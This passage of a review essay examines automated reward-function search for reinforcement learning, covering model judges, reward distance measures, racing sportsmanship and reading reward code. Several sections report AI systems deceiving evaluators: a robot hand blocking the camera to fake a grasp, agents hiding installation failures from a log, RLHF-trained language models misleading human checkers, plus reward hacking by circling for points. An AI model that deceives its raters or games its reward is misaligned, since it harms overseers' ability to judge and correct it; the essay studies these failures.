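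Surprisingly, ERA-U still ranked second overall with this judge choosing its reward functions. This may be partly because ERA-U shows the judge numerical readings from the simulator as well as pictures. RDA, whose judge did not get those readings, performed inconsistently on Assistax and HumanoidBench. The judge also only needs to rank the candidates roughly correctly, which it can do even if its marks are too high or too low.

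People still had to correct the judging process. The model judge had been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. The researchers noticed this when they looked at the clips, and rendered them again. They also found inaccurate task descriptions. Having people check only the ratings that a rater is unsure about would not be a reliable shortcut. In the human ratings, low-confidence ratings were slightly closer to the benchmark than medium-confidence ones, although the differences were too small to be sure which was closer.

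### Whether later rounds recover the designer's reward

A search might improve behaviour by gradually approaching the rule the benchmark's designer intended. To test this, the BIRD researchers compared the generated reward functions with the reference rewards using EPIC, a measure from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020).

Comparing two reward functions number by number would be misleading. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. So does adding a bonus for moving towards a goal and an equivalent penalty for moving away, if the two cancel out over time. EPIC removes bonuses of this kind, then measures the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moments. It converts the correlation to a distance:

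$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A distance of 0 means the rewards favour the same behaviour, about 0.7 means they are unrelated, and 1 means they are opposites.

The researchers measured this distance over five rounds for four methods, on the ten Meta-World tasks and four MuJoCo tasks. On Meta-World, three of the methods produced rewards about 0.2 from the reference reward, equivalent to a correlation of 0.92. Random rewards were 0.65 from it. On MuJoCo, the methods' distances were between 0.3 and 0.45. The language model therefore wrote rewards fairly similar to the designers' without having seen them.

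The searches produced better policies, but further rounds rarely brought their rewards closer to the designers' rewards. Among 40 combinations of method and task on Meta-World, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. On MuJoCo, two methods moved away from the reference reward, one stayed level and only CARD moved closer. The distance had almost no relationship with the benchmark score, with correlations of −0.08 and 0.08 on the two groups of tasks.

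An example from Gleave and colleagues, adapted to driving, shows why the difference could matter. Suppose a car behind a cyclist should ideally pass with plenty of room, otherwise wait, and only as a last resort squeeze past. A reward that keeps the first choice but ranks squeezing past above waiting will produce the same behaviour on a wide road, where the car can always pass with plenty of room. On a lane too narrow for that, a car following this reward will squeeze past when it should wait.

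The measurements can't show how often the searches produced rewards like the second one. The researchers sampled 1,024 moments from the behaviour of a competent policy, so the distance mostly reflects situations that arise when things go well. Two rewards could match on competent driving but differ on what to do after a mistake. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all realistic situations, and their experiments used sources such as random actions. *STARC* (2023) also proves that no measure of EPIC's type is "sound", which means that even when the distance between two rewards is small, optimising one can sacrifice a large share of what was achievable under the other.

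The reference reward is also not a reliable stand-in for what people want. The researchers didn't measure distances on HumanoidBench, but a search that perfectly recovered its walking reward would have produced a rule that rewards hopping backwards. Moving away from a reference reward could therefore make the reward better or worse, and the measured distances don't show which.

### Whether stronger search will widen the gap

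The BIRD paper hypothesises that, as reward search becomes stronger, the gap between score and naturalness will widen unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Its results show that the gap remains, since neither of its best methods, ERA-U and ERA-S, consistently combined success with naturalness on Assistax or HumanoidBench. The paper does not test whether the gap widens, which would require comparing naturalness between early and late rounds, or between weaker and stronger methods.

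Theory doesn't settle whether a higher score means better behaviour. Quality never falls as the score rises if the judge's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the same is true if the judge overrates every policy by the same amount. The outcome depends on whether the search can reach behaviour that the judge overrates more than the rest.

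The gap can also widen without behaviour getting worse. Wahi describes an automated system that revised the instructions for a language model whose job included identifying defects. One revision raised the share of explanations that a model judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

The forecast is therefore more likely to hold for some tasks than for others. There are few ways to pass a test for an open drawer without opening the drawer, so a stronger search should mostly find better ways to open it. But many movements other than normal walking would carry a body upright at one metre per second, and a patient would hate many of the ways to touch an itch. Considerate driving is more like these tasks than like opening a drawer, because so much of it depends on how the car passes the cyclist.

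## Whether judges can see and agree on what a norm requires

Motor racing has a well-developed norm for overtaking. Drivers try to beat their rivals but expect them to leave room and not to gain places by shoving. The FIA, which governs international motor sport, sets out who must give way in its *Formula 1 Driving Standards Guidelines* (2025). GPblog's *Inside the FIA's newly released driving standards document for Formula 1* reports that a driver overtaking on the inside has a right to room if their car's front axle is level with the other car's mirror before the apex, the innermost point of the corner. The defending driver must then not hit the overtaking car or force it off the track.

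The FIA stresses that these are guidelines, not regulations, and that the stewards, who decide on penalties, must judge many incidents subjectively. The FIA (2025) says it introduced the guidelines in 2022 because drivers asked for them, and it now reviews them with drivers every year. Sportsmanship is therefore a norm in the full sense, and the people it affects still argue about what it requires.

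### A search for a sporting racing driver

Sony AI had to deal with this norm when it built GT Sophy, an agent that beat top human players of the Gran Turismo racing games. Its project lead, Peter Wurman, told Gran Turismo that the team had underestimated how hard it would be to make the agent sporting without being too aggressive or too timid. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On*, the team had no precise rules or dataset to work from. Experts wrote and refined the agent's reward function over time, including a term meant to identify which car was to blame for a collision.

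Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to replace that work with a search that starts from one sentence, which says the agent should "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". (Michel Ma is not the Ma who led Eureka.) In each round, the language model GPT-4o writes ten reward functions. A filter drops the five that fit earlier preferences least well, and an agent is trained on each of the other five. A model judge, GPT-4.1, compares all ten pairs of agents to pick a winner. One of the researchers watches the winner and writes comments, which GPT-4o uses in the next round. After four rounds, the researchers use the winning reward function to train a final agent for five times as long.

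The final agents started last in a field of 20 cars and raced four laps against the game's built-in drivers. The researchers ran each version of the search ten times. One version trained a single reward function per round, so the model judge had nothing to choose between. Another kept the judge but replaced the person's comments with a model's.

| Version of the search | Comments from | Agents trained per round | Final agents within the limits | Final agents that beat GT Sophy |
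|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | A person | 5 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Single reward function | A person | 1 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human comments | A model | 5 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The limits cover time spent touching other cars and time spent off the track. If the source of the comments made no difference, a split as uneven as ten against three would occur about three times in a thousand. The difference between ten and eight could easily be chance. Human comments therefore seem to have mattered more for clean racing than the wider search did. REvolve's experiments couldn't separate the effect of comments from the effect of votes, but here a model did all the voting and the comments still made a large difference.

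The comparison is partly unfair to the model, because the researchers told it to describe the agent objectively and not to say whether any behaviour was good or bad, while the human commentator was free to criticise. A model with the same freedom might have done better. The commentator was also one of the researchers and knew the game and the project's aims, so an outsider's comments might have helped less.

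The limits are only a rough stand-in for sportsmanship. Ma and colleagues trained GT Sophy five times and used the highest contact and off-track times from those runs as the limits. They counted any agent that exceeded either limit as finishing last. They added the off-track limit because some agents gained places through illegal shortcuts. GT Sophy always passes by definition, which the researchers acknowledge biases the test in its favour. But the limits are also loose for new agents, which need only match GT Sophy's worst runs.

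Neither limit takes account of blame. A car builds up contact time when a rival rams it from behind, but not when it forces a rival onto the grass without touching it, although the FIA's guidelines count both this and a collision as failures. The ten successes show that the agents raced about as cleanly as GT Sophy by these two measures, but not that other drivers would call them fair. The opponents in these races were programs, which couldn't object to unfair driving.

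### What 79 per cent agreement could mean

The researchers also checked the model judge against people. Ten people who knew the game watched pairs of agents from ten rounds of the search and chose the better one, with at least two people judging each pair. Two people made the same choice 78.5 per cent of the time. The model judge agreed with people 74.1 per cent of the time when it had both video and readings from the game, such as speeds and positions. Agreement was 71.5 per cent with the readings alone and 63.0 per cent with video alone, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

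There were at most 100 pairs, so the gap of about four points between people and the full model judge is within the margin of error. The 11-point drop when the judge worked without the readings is more likely to be real.

Ma and colleagues suggest that 78.5 per cent can be seen as an upper bound for the model. Whether it is one depends on why people disagreed. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each person finds it with probability $p$, making mistakes independently of everyone else. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

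$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.785$$

which gives $p \approx 0.88$. A perfect judge would then agree with people 88 per cent of the time, well above the supposed bound. The model judge's 74.1 per cent would mean that it was right about 82 per cent of the time. Collecting more votes per pair would bring the majority closer to the right answer.

The same 78.5 per cent could arise if judges all agreed on 57 per cent of the pairs and split evenly on the other 43 per cent. In that case, no judge could do better than 78.5 per cent, and more votes would only confirm the split. A norm that settles 57 per cent of cases can still be useful, and the stewards' guidelines also leave many incidents open. But a search picks a winner even when the norm favours neither agent.

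A lasting minority preference would also fit the figure. If 88 per cent of raters always preferred one style of racing and 12 per cent the other, two random raters would again agree about 79 per cent of the time. Showing people some pairs twice would reveal how often they make mistakes. Having all ten people judge the same pairs would show whether the disagreements come from particular pairs or particular people.

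It is also unclear how much of the agreement concerns sportsmanship. The raters judged agents against the whole instruction, which begins with winning races. If one agent passes ten cars and another spins off at the first corner, raters can agree without thinking about etiquette. If both agents win by pushing rivals aside, raters may agree that neither is sporting but, because they have to pick one, choose differently. The agreement figure could overstate or understate how far people agree on the norm.

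Real racing has a procedure for such disagreements. After controversies over penalties, the FIA consulted the drivers and amended the guidelines, as the racing site Crash reports in *What you need to know about F1's tweaked penalty and driving standards*. The FIA (2026) published the new version in March. In a reward search, a vote between two clips can't trigger such a revision. Raters who disagree can't explain their reasons to each other, and the drivers affected by a manoeuvre have no say unless they are also raters.

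### What a clip leaves out

Judges can also agree and all be wrong if the recording hides the same thing from each of them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from joint work with DeepMind that trained agents on people's choices between short clips. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to block the camera's view of it, which made an empty hand look like a successful grasp. Raters preferred clips that looked like a grasp, and training reinforced whatever produced them, so nobody had to build in an intention to deceive.

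Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when raters see only part of what an agent does. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the value it appears to have to a rater who sees the recording and guesses the rest. Both are averages over many attempts. On some attempts the rater overestimates the value, and on others underestimates it. If the average sizes of these errors are $E^+(\pi)$ and $E^-(\pi)$, then

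$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Suppose training produces a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. The left-hand side is then larger for the trained policy, so that policy must cause more overestimation or less underestimation than the best one. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They prove that at least one must occur if training from unlimited human comparisons settles on a policy that isn't truly the best, provided that the true best isn't also one of the best-looking. The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same observation. The subtraction doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, so it also applies when a reward search picks the best-looking of forty policies.

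In one of their examples of this incentive, an agent installs a piece of software and can then attempt a second installation, while the rater sees only a log. The total value is 11 if the second installation succeeds, −4 if it fails and the failure appears in the log, and 1 if the agent stops after the first installation. The agent can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure has a value of −5 if the user counts the concealment as a further loss of 1.

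When the second installation doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. A rater who thinks the two equally likely will value such a log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. If half of all attempts succeed, the two ways of attempting the installation compare as follows.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Log any failure | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
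| Hide any failure | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3.0 | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 |

The rater prefers the agent that hides its failures, even while suspecting that a silent log conceals a failure half the time. With these values, the rater would prefer honest logging only if therater's probability of a concealed failure were above 5/6. In general, the threshold is $5/(5+r)$, where $r$ is the penalty for concealment.

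Greater suspicion can cause overjustification instead. If the second installation is likely to fail, the agent should stop after the first. But a very suspicious rater takes the resulting silence to mean that the agent is hiding something, so the agent looks better if it tries and fails openly. A driving agent under similar suspicion might give a cyclist far more room than needed, obstructing oncoming traffic, because a modest gap doesn't show up on camera.

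Knowing exactly what raters can't see helps, but doesn't always solve the problem. Lang and colleagues corrected for the rater's limited view in four small simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, and this produced the best policy in three. In the fourth, the votes weren't enough to determine the best policy, because a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. For the same reason, if no clip shows the gap between car and bicycle, even unlimited votes can't reveal how much raters would care about it.

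### Evidence that training can mislead raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. They then gave people three minutes to check each answer or ten minutes to check each program.

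People approved the trained models' work more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent, and the share of wrong answers they accepted in the two question-answering experiments rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. Some faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote. They also tended to be harder to read, so raters depended more on those tests.

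A later check of the code casts doubt on part of this. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model that scored the answers during training never received the story, so it could reward a convincing argument but could not check whether the argument was true.

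Chandna and colleagues reran one of the question-answering experiments with the full text and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had barely improved in the original experiment. When they took the text away again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the part with human raters or the programming experiment, though they found that the programming experiment had also used shortened inputs. They accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

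Wen's human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model's work after the model is trained. The correction undermines the claim that ordinary, well-run training would have as large an effect. It also supports the argument about partial observation, because the fault was that the judge couldn't see the evidence, and supplying it led to more correct answers.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in separate tests. Training on feedback increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48 per cent, to over 80 per cent. In a marketplace test, it also increased all four kinds of misleading talk measured, including paltering (using true statements to create a false impression).

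Reward search probably puts less optimisation pressure on its judges than these methods do. Its policies learn from reward code, not directly from votes, and raters use their votes to choose among dozens of candidates rather than to adjust a model thousands of times. Raters can favour a misleading policy only if one appears among those candidates. But the search can easily produce some misleading behaviour by chance, such as a close pass that looks wide from a camera behind the car.

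### Giving judges more to go on

The simplest remedy is to give judges information they can't get from the camera image alone. OpenAI dealt with the false grasp by adding thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth. In Gran Turismo, adding the game's readings to the video raised the model judge's agreement with people by 11 points, while adding video to the readings raised it by less than three. A force reading would have shown judges that the robot was pressing on a patient's arm with three kilonewtons.

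Agreement with people is a poor measure of how useful such readings are, however. The human raters in the Gran Turismo test saw only video. If the readings revealed a light touch between two cars that people had missed, a judge that correctly took it into account could score lower for disagreeing with them. A better test would give people the readings too and see whether they changed their minds. Racing stewards already use both kinds of evidence. The FIA describes its guidelines for the electric racing series Formula E as something to consider alongside video, technical evidence, and statements from drivers and teams. But someone still has to decide which readings to show, and a designer can easily omit one that matters. REvolve's list of variables, for example, doesn't include the sideways gap to other road users.

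Longer clips help if the behaviour takes time to show. Raters in the 2017 system saw clips of one or two seconds, according to DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, while REvolve's clips lasted 30 to 40 seconds. The Gran Turismo judge received only the first lap or the first three minutes of a race, whichever ended sooner, from recordings of 10 to 30 minutes. It described two agents side by side in 15-second pieces of footage, and a language model then chose between them from the descriptions. An agent that raced cleanly for the first lap and forced other cars aside in the other three laps could therefore win the comparison.

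None of these studies varied the length of the clips to measure its effect. More footage from the same angle wouldn't have exposed the false grasp. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes judging them. For many racing incidents, a few seconds showing where both cars were at the apex would be more useful than footage of another lap.

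Expert raters don't necessarily agree with one another, even if they notice things that others miss. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to use the same scoring guide to rate 360 responses that language models gave to invented mental-health messages. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings have almost nothing in common. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities rated, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum.

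The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another prioritised keeping the patient engaged, and the third stressed the patient's culture. Averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them held. Jafari and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve such disagreements and learn from them.

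Three psychiatrists are too few to represent a profession. Their ratings may also overstate how much judges would disagree in a search based on pairwise votes. Some of the disagreement came from raters who consistently scored higher or lower than their colleagues, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Pairwise voting removes this difference, because a rater who is equally generous to both options still picks the same winner, but it doesn't remove disagreement about whether safety or engagement matters more. Racing experts may agree more because drivers and officials have reached a common standard through years of argument, but the Gran Turismo study didn't compare experienced stewards with ordinary players.

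In RDA, a model judge splits an instruction into subtasks, such as walking to a package and placing both hands on it. It scores each subtask from 0 to 1 using video and a log of the reward terms, and explains its scores. On four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies averaged 0.70 for following the instruction, against 0.47 for Eureka's, although RDA's success rate was slightly lower. The instruction-following scores again came from a model rather than people.

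The subtasks did little to improve how well the robots followed instructions. On the two tasks where Lee and colleagues tested the parts of RDA separately, visual analysis had already brought the score for following instructions to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks raised it only to 0.84, while the success rate rose from 0.83 to 1, so the subtasks mainly helped the robots complete the tasks.

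Subtask scores could still help enforce a norm, but not in the way RDA combines them. RDA keeps the reward function whose policy has the highest average score. Suppose a judge scores overtaking in four parts: the approach, the move out, the gap and the return to the lane. A car that scores 1 on three parts but 0.2 on the gap averages 0.8 and beats a car that scores 0.75 on all four, so the search would keep the car that passes too close. Setting a minimum score for every part would prevent this, provided the gap is on the list. RDA builds its list from the instruction and lets the model reword subtasks between rounds, but keeps their number fixed. If the original list left out courtesy to the cyclist, the model could add it only by rewriting another subtask to include it.

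## Whether people can check a reward function by reading it

Supporters of reward search argue that people can spot omissions in a reward function by reading it before training, just as a careful reader could notice that a list of subtasks leaves out courtesy to the cyclist. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is a neural network, which nobody can read line by line. REvolve instead produces about a page of Python, and Hazra and colleagues argue that this makes it more suitable for safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving.

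An engineer can see which terms the code contains and can delete one or change its weight. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) makes a similar case for readable rewards, especially when people have to debug them. It adds that a simpler reward is easier to understand but may give the agent too little feedback to learn efficiently. For safety, however, a reader has to be able to predict from the code how an agent trained on it will behave.

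### Eight checks on driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight "sanity checks" for reward functions and applies them to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | What the checker needs besides the reward |
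|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, not an outcome, that could change which driving is best | A separate statement of the goal |
| 2. Preference order | Two drives that people and the reward rank differently | People's ranking |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A crash rate that the reward accepts and people would not | An acceptable crash rate |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad habits that the reward pays for | Trained agents to watch |
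| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but that no term measures | A list of those outcomes |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Nothing |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Terms tuned until a particular agent did well | The history of the design |
| 8. Incomplete description | Missing details, such as the length of a time step | The published paper |

Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised lane changes, which would discourage the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

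Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for a few simple drives using the reward functions from nine papers. Seven of the nine gave a higher total to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. Even the strictest would allow a crash rate 2,000 times the researchers' estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, though one of the nine was designed for a racing game and shouldn't be held to that standard.

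These results are evidence both for and against checking reward functions by reading them. Specialists wrote and published these rewards with serious mistakes, even though they could read the formulas. But Knox and colleagues found the mistakes with arithmetic, without training any cars. They had to write to the researchers behind nine of the ten papers they studied most closely, because the published descriptions were incomplete. A search that saves its reward programs would make the complete reward function easier to get.

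### How much driving cancels out a crash

The third check is easy to try on a simple reward that pays one point per metre of progress and deducts 1,000 points for a collision. In general, if a reward pays $r$ points per metre and deducts $c$ for a crash, a car that crashes once every $d$ metres earns $rd - c$ points per crash. A parked car earns nothing, so the two are level when

$$d = \frac{c}{r} = \frac{1000}{1} = 1000 \text{ metres}$$

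Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked under this reward for any car that averages more than a kilometre between crashes. The reward also fails the second check, because a car that crashes halfway through a ten-kilometre trip earns 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 points, while a parked car earns zero.

To demand 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 100 million points. But an untrained car crashes constantly, so with a penalty that large it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving gets better.

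### REvolve's winning driving reward

Hazra and colleagues print the best driving reward function from their human-guided search in an appendix. The function rewards speed, smooth steering and closeness to the centre of the road. The penalty is 100 for a collision and 10 for driving below 4.5 metres per second (about 10 miles per hour). From these numbers alone, a reader would think that a crash is penalised ten times as heavily as a moment of slow driving.

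The last step of the program limits each step's total to between −1 and 1. A crash therefore scores −1, the same as a single step of slow driving, and one step of good driving cancels it out. A car that sat still for a full run of 1,000 steps would score −1,000, while one that crashed immediately would score −1. The language model's prompt suggested scaling rewards to a range such as −1 to 1, which may have encouraged this flaw.

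The car still has an incentive to avoid crashing, since a collision ends the run and forfeits all later reward. Hazra and colleagues trained their cars with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, so an endless stream of one point per step has a discounted total of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points. A car that is likely to drive well therefore loses a lot of expected reward if it crashes.

A car that expects a long wait has much less to lose. Suppose it is stuck for $n$ steps behind a cyclist riding at less than 4.5 metres per second, and after that can drive perfectly. If the end of the run is far off, the value of waiting is about

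$$-\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} 0.99^t + \sum_{t=n}^{\infty} 0.99^t = 100\,(2 \times 0.99^n - 1)$$

Once $n$ reaches 70, this is below −1, the value of crashing at once, so hitting the cyclist scores higher than waiting. A trained car might find something better to do, such as overtaking, and it may never have had to choose between the two in simulated traffic. A reader could still find the problem with a calculator, but only if they thought of this situation and knew the discount factor, which isn't in the reward code.

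The fifth check, for missing attributes, takes a minute. The program does not use the distance to the object ahead, although the language model could have included it. Its only information about other road users is whether the car has hit something. The winning reward from the version of REvolve without human raters does include a bonus for keeping a distance from the object ahead.

The speed term contains a mistake that is harder to see. The program first computes a speed score $s$, which is 1 at the ideal speed of 9.75 metres per second and −1 anywhere outside the target range of 9 to 10.5. It then converts the score to a reward:

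$$\frac{2}{1+e^{s/0.5}}$$

This expression gets smaller as $s$ gets larger, so the ideal speed earns 0.24 points and a speed outside the range earns 1.76. The total is capped at 1, so a car doing 11 metres per second would get the maximum reward however far it strayed from the centre and however jerkily it steered. But according to a comment in the code, the term rewards an optimal speed.

This is probably a printing error. The car trained on the winning reward scored 0.84 out of 1 on the researchers' hand-written driving formula, which would be surprising if the reward had given it nothing for its position. But careful driving at the target speed can earn the maximum under the printed code, so the researchers might have trained the car on that code and been lucky. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of errors in optimisation models written by language models, notes that a reversed sign is often harder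 to detect than a missing term because the term is still present.

A reader also has to follow the program to the end. In the reward from the version without raters, the "collision penalty" is a small positive number. This is harmless only because a later line replaces the whole total with −1 after a crash.

### Experts and a reward with four numbers

These mistakes involve several interacting lines of code, so a much simpler reward might be easier to judge. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested experts on a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water world. The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while thirsty.

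Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. Of their reward functions, 83 per cent were correct when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. But 53 per cent failed in at least one layout, meaning that even an agent that maximised the reward perfectly would not have done the task as well as possible in that layout.

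The main cause was that the experts judged each state separately and didn't think about how rewards add up. Eighty-three per cent described their choices this way. One expert gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink for ever, even though the ranking looks sensible.

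A round trip to the food earns the agent less per step than staying at the water. Suppose the food is nine steps away. The agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points on the way there. It then earns 10 points by eating for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, and loses 9 points walking back hungry and thirsty. The total is 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way out. Staying at the water earns 0.3 points on most steps.

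These experts wrote their rewards under time pressure, and someone checking another person's work might be more careful. But the experts knew the task and had only four numbers to consider. A driving reward has more terms, and a reader may not know every situation in which those terms will interact.

Booth and colleagues also found that how well a reward function works depends on the learning algorithm, so people can't judge it by reading the reward function alone. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only between 0.04 and 0.12. When they changed the whole algorithm, using 107 rewards that experts had written, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

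Such low correlations may partly reflect chance, since rewards that perform almost equally well can easily swap ranks. But when the researchers repeated the most extreme cases many more times, the differences remained. With one reward, the agent learned well under one algorithm and almost nothing under another.

The experts had the same problem. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because the experts had fitted the reward to the algorithm and settings they were using. Reward search automates the same trial and error. REvolve tested its driving rewards with a single learning algorithm, so its winning reward may have done well partly because it suited that algorithm.

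### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

An alternative to predicting behaviour from code is to test the reward on behaviour that people have already judged. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure for this called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person says which of two recordings is better, for a number of pairs, and a program calculates which recording in each pair earns more reward. If the reward agrees with the person on $P$ pairs and disagrees on $Q$, and there are no ties, the coefficient is

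$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. For example, the simple driving reward gives one point per metre and −1,000 for a crash.

| The person prefers | over | Total rewards | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete 5 km drive | Staying parked | 5,000 and 0 | Yes |
| A complete 5 km drive | A crash after 2.5 km | 5,000 and 1,500 | Yes |
| A safe stop after 4 km | A safe stop after 1 km | 4,000 and 1,000 | Yes |
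| Staying parked | A crash after 0.5 km | 0 and −500 | Yes |
| Staying parked | A crash after 2.5 km | 0 and 1,500 | No |

The coefficient is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. It counts disagreements without weighing how serious they are, so a reward that favours a crash can still have a fairly high coefficient. It can also detect a missing term. Suppose the person adds a sixth pair, preferring a complete drive that gives a cyclist plenty of room to one that passes closely. The reward gives both drives 5,000 points, and the full formula, which allows for ties, lowers the coefficient to 0.55. Without that pair, the coefficient would not measure how the reward treats cyclists.

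Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, again in the food-and-water world. In each round, participants chose between two reward functions, and the right choice was the one that trained better agents. They could always watch recordings that an expert had ranked. With only the reward functions and recordings, participants chose correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding the coefficient raised this to 93 per cent, and adding a chart of the rankings as well raised it to 95 per cent.

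Without the coefficient, 55 per cent of the 11 participants did no better than chance. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function" and guess the result. However, three made no mistakes without help, so some people can judge a reward function by reading it. The researchers deliberately included rewards that looked sensible one state at a time, so reading might work better on an ordinary selection.

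In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task: tuning the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see the total reward for each recording in 15 pairs, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other five. With standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was also slow, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

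An automated search can calculate the coefficient itself, but needs enough preference judgements for it to be useful. In the Gran Turismo search, Ma and colleagues used it to discard half of the reward functions before training. They later tested how well it predicted which of two rewards would produce the preferred agent, and found that it did clearly better than chance only with about 100 preferences. Each search had collected ten per round, so the filter had at most 30 to use, in the fourth and last round. Ma and colleagues conclude that the filter probably helped little.

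Muslimani and colleagues found that ranking just 12 recordings gave nearly the same results as ranking 1,200. A full ranking of 12 recordings contains 66 pairs, though, which is more feedback than the number 12 suggests. They also used a four-by-four grid world. Racing against 19 other cars offers far more ways to behave, so it isn't surprising that it takes more comparisons.

### Loopholes that look like sensible rewards

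In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model wrote a reward for a grid puzzle that included 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect those points, and solved the puzzle only about 5 per cent of the time. The term was visible in the code, but it looks like a reasonable way to encourage progress. The system detected the problem only after training, from the agent's high reward and low success rate, and then sent the language model a warning.

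*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour as impractical in a domain as complex as driving. It calls for automatic checks, and suggests starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic situations. Comparing a new reward with a trusted one isn't a good way to check it either. In Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues found almost no relationship between how closely a generated reward matched the experts' reward and how well the agent trained with it raced.

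Supporters could object that the eight checks are the wrong standard for these rewards, because in reward search the fitness measure defines the goal and the reward is only a means of training a good policy. Knox and colleagues accept designing shaping rewards by trial and error if designers keep them separate from the true reward. On this view, REvolve's winning reward needs only to have produced good driving, whatever it implies about crashes. But if the reward doesn't define what the car should do, people learn less from reading it about whether the car is safe, which weakens the original claim.

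No one seems to have tested how well people find faults in rewards written by language models. The studies by Booth and by Muslimani used rewards that people had written or tuned. Generated code might be easier to check because it has named components and comments, or harder because the comments can describe something the code doesn't do, as in REvolve's speed term.

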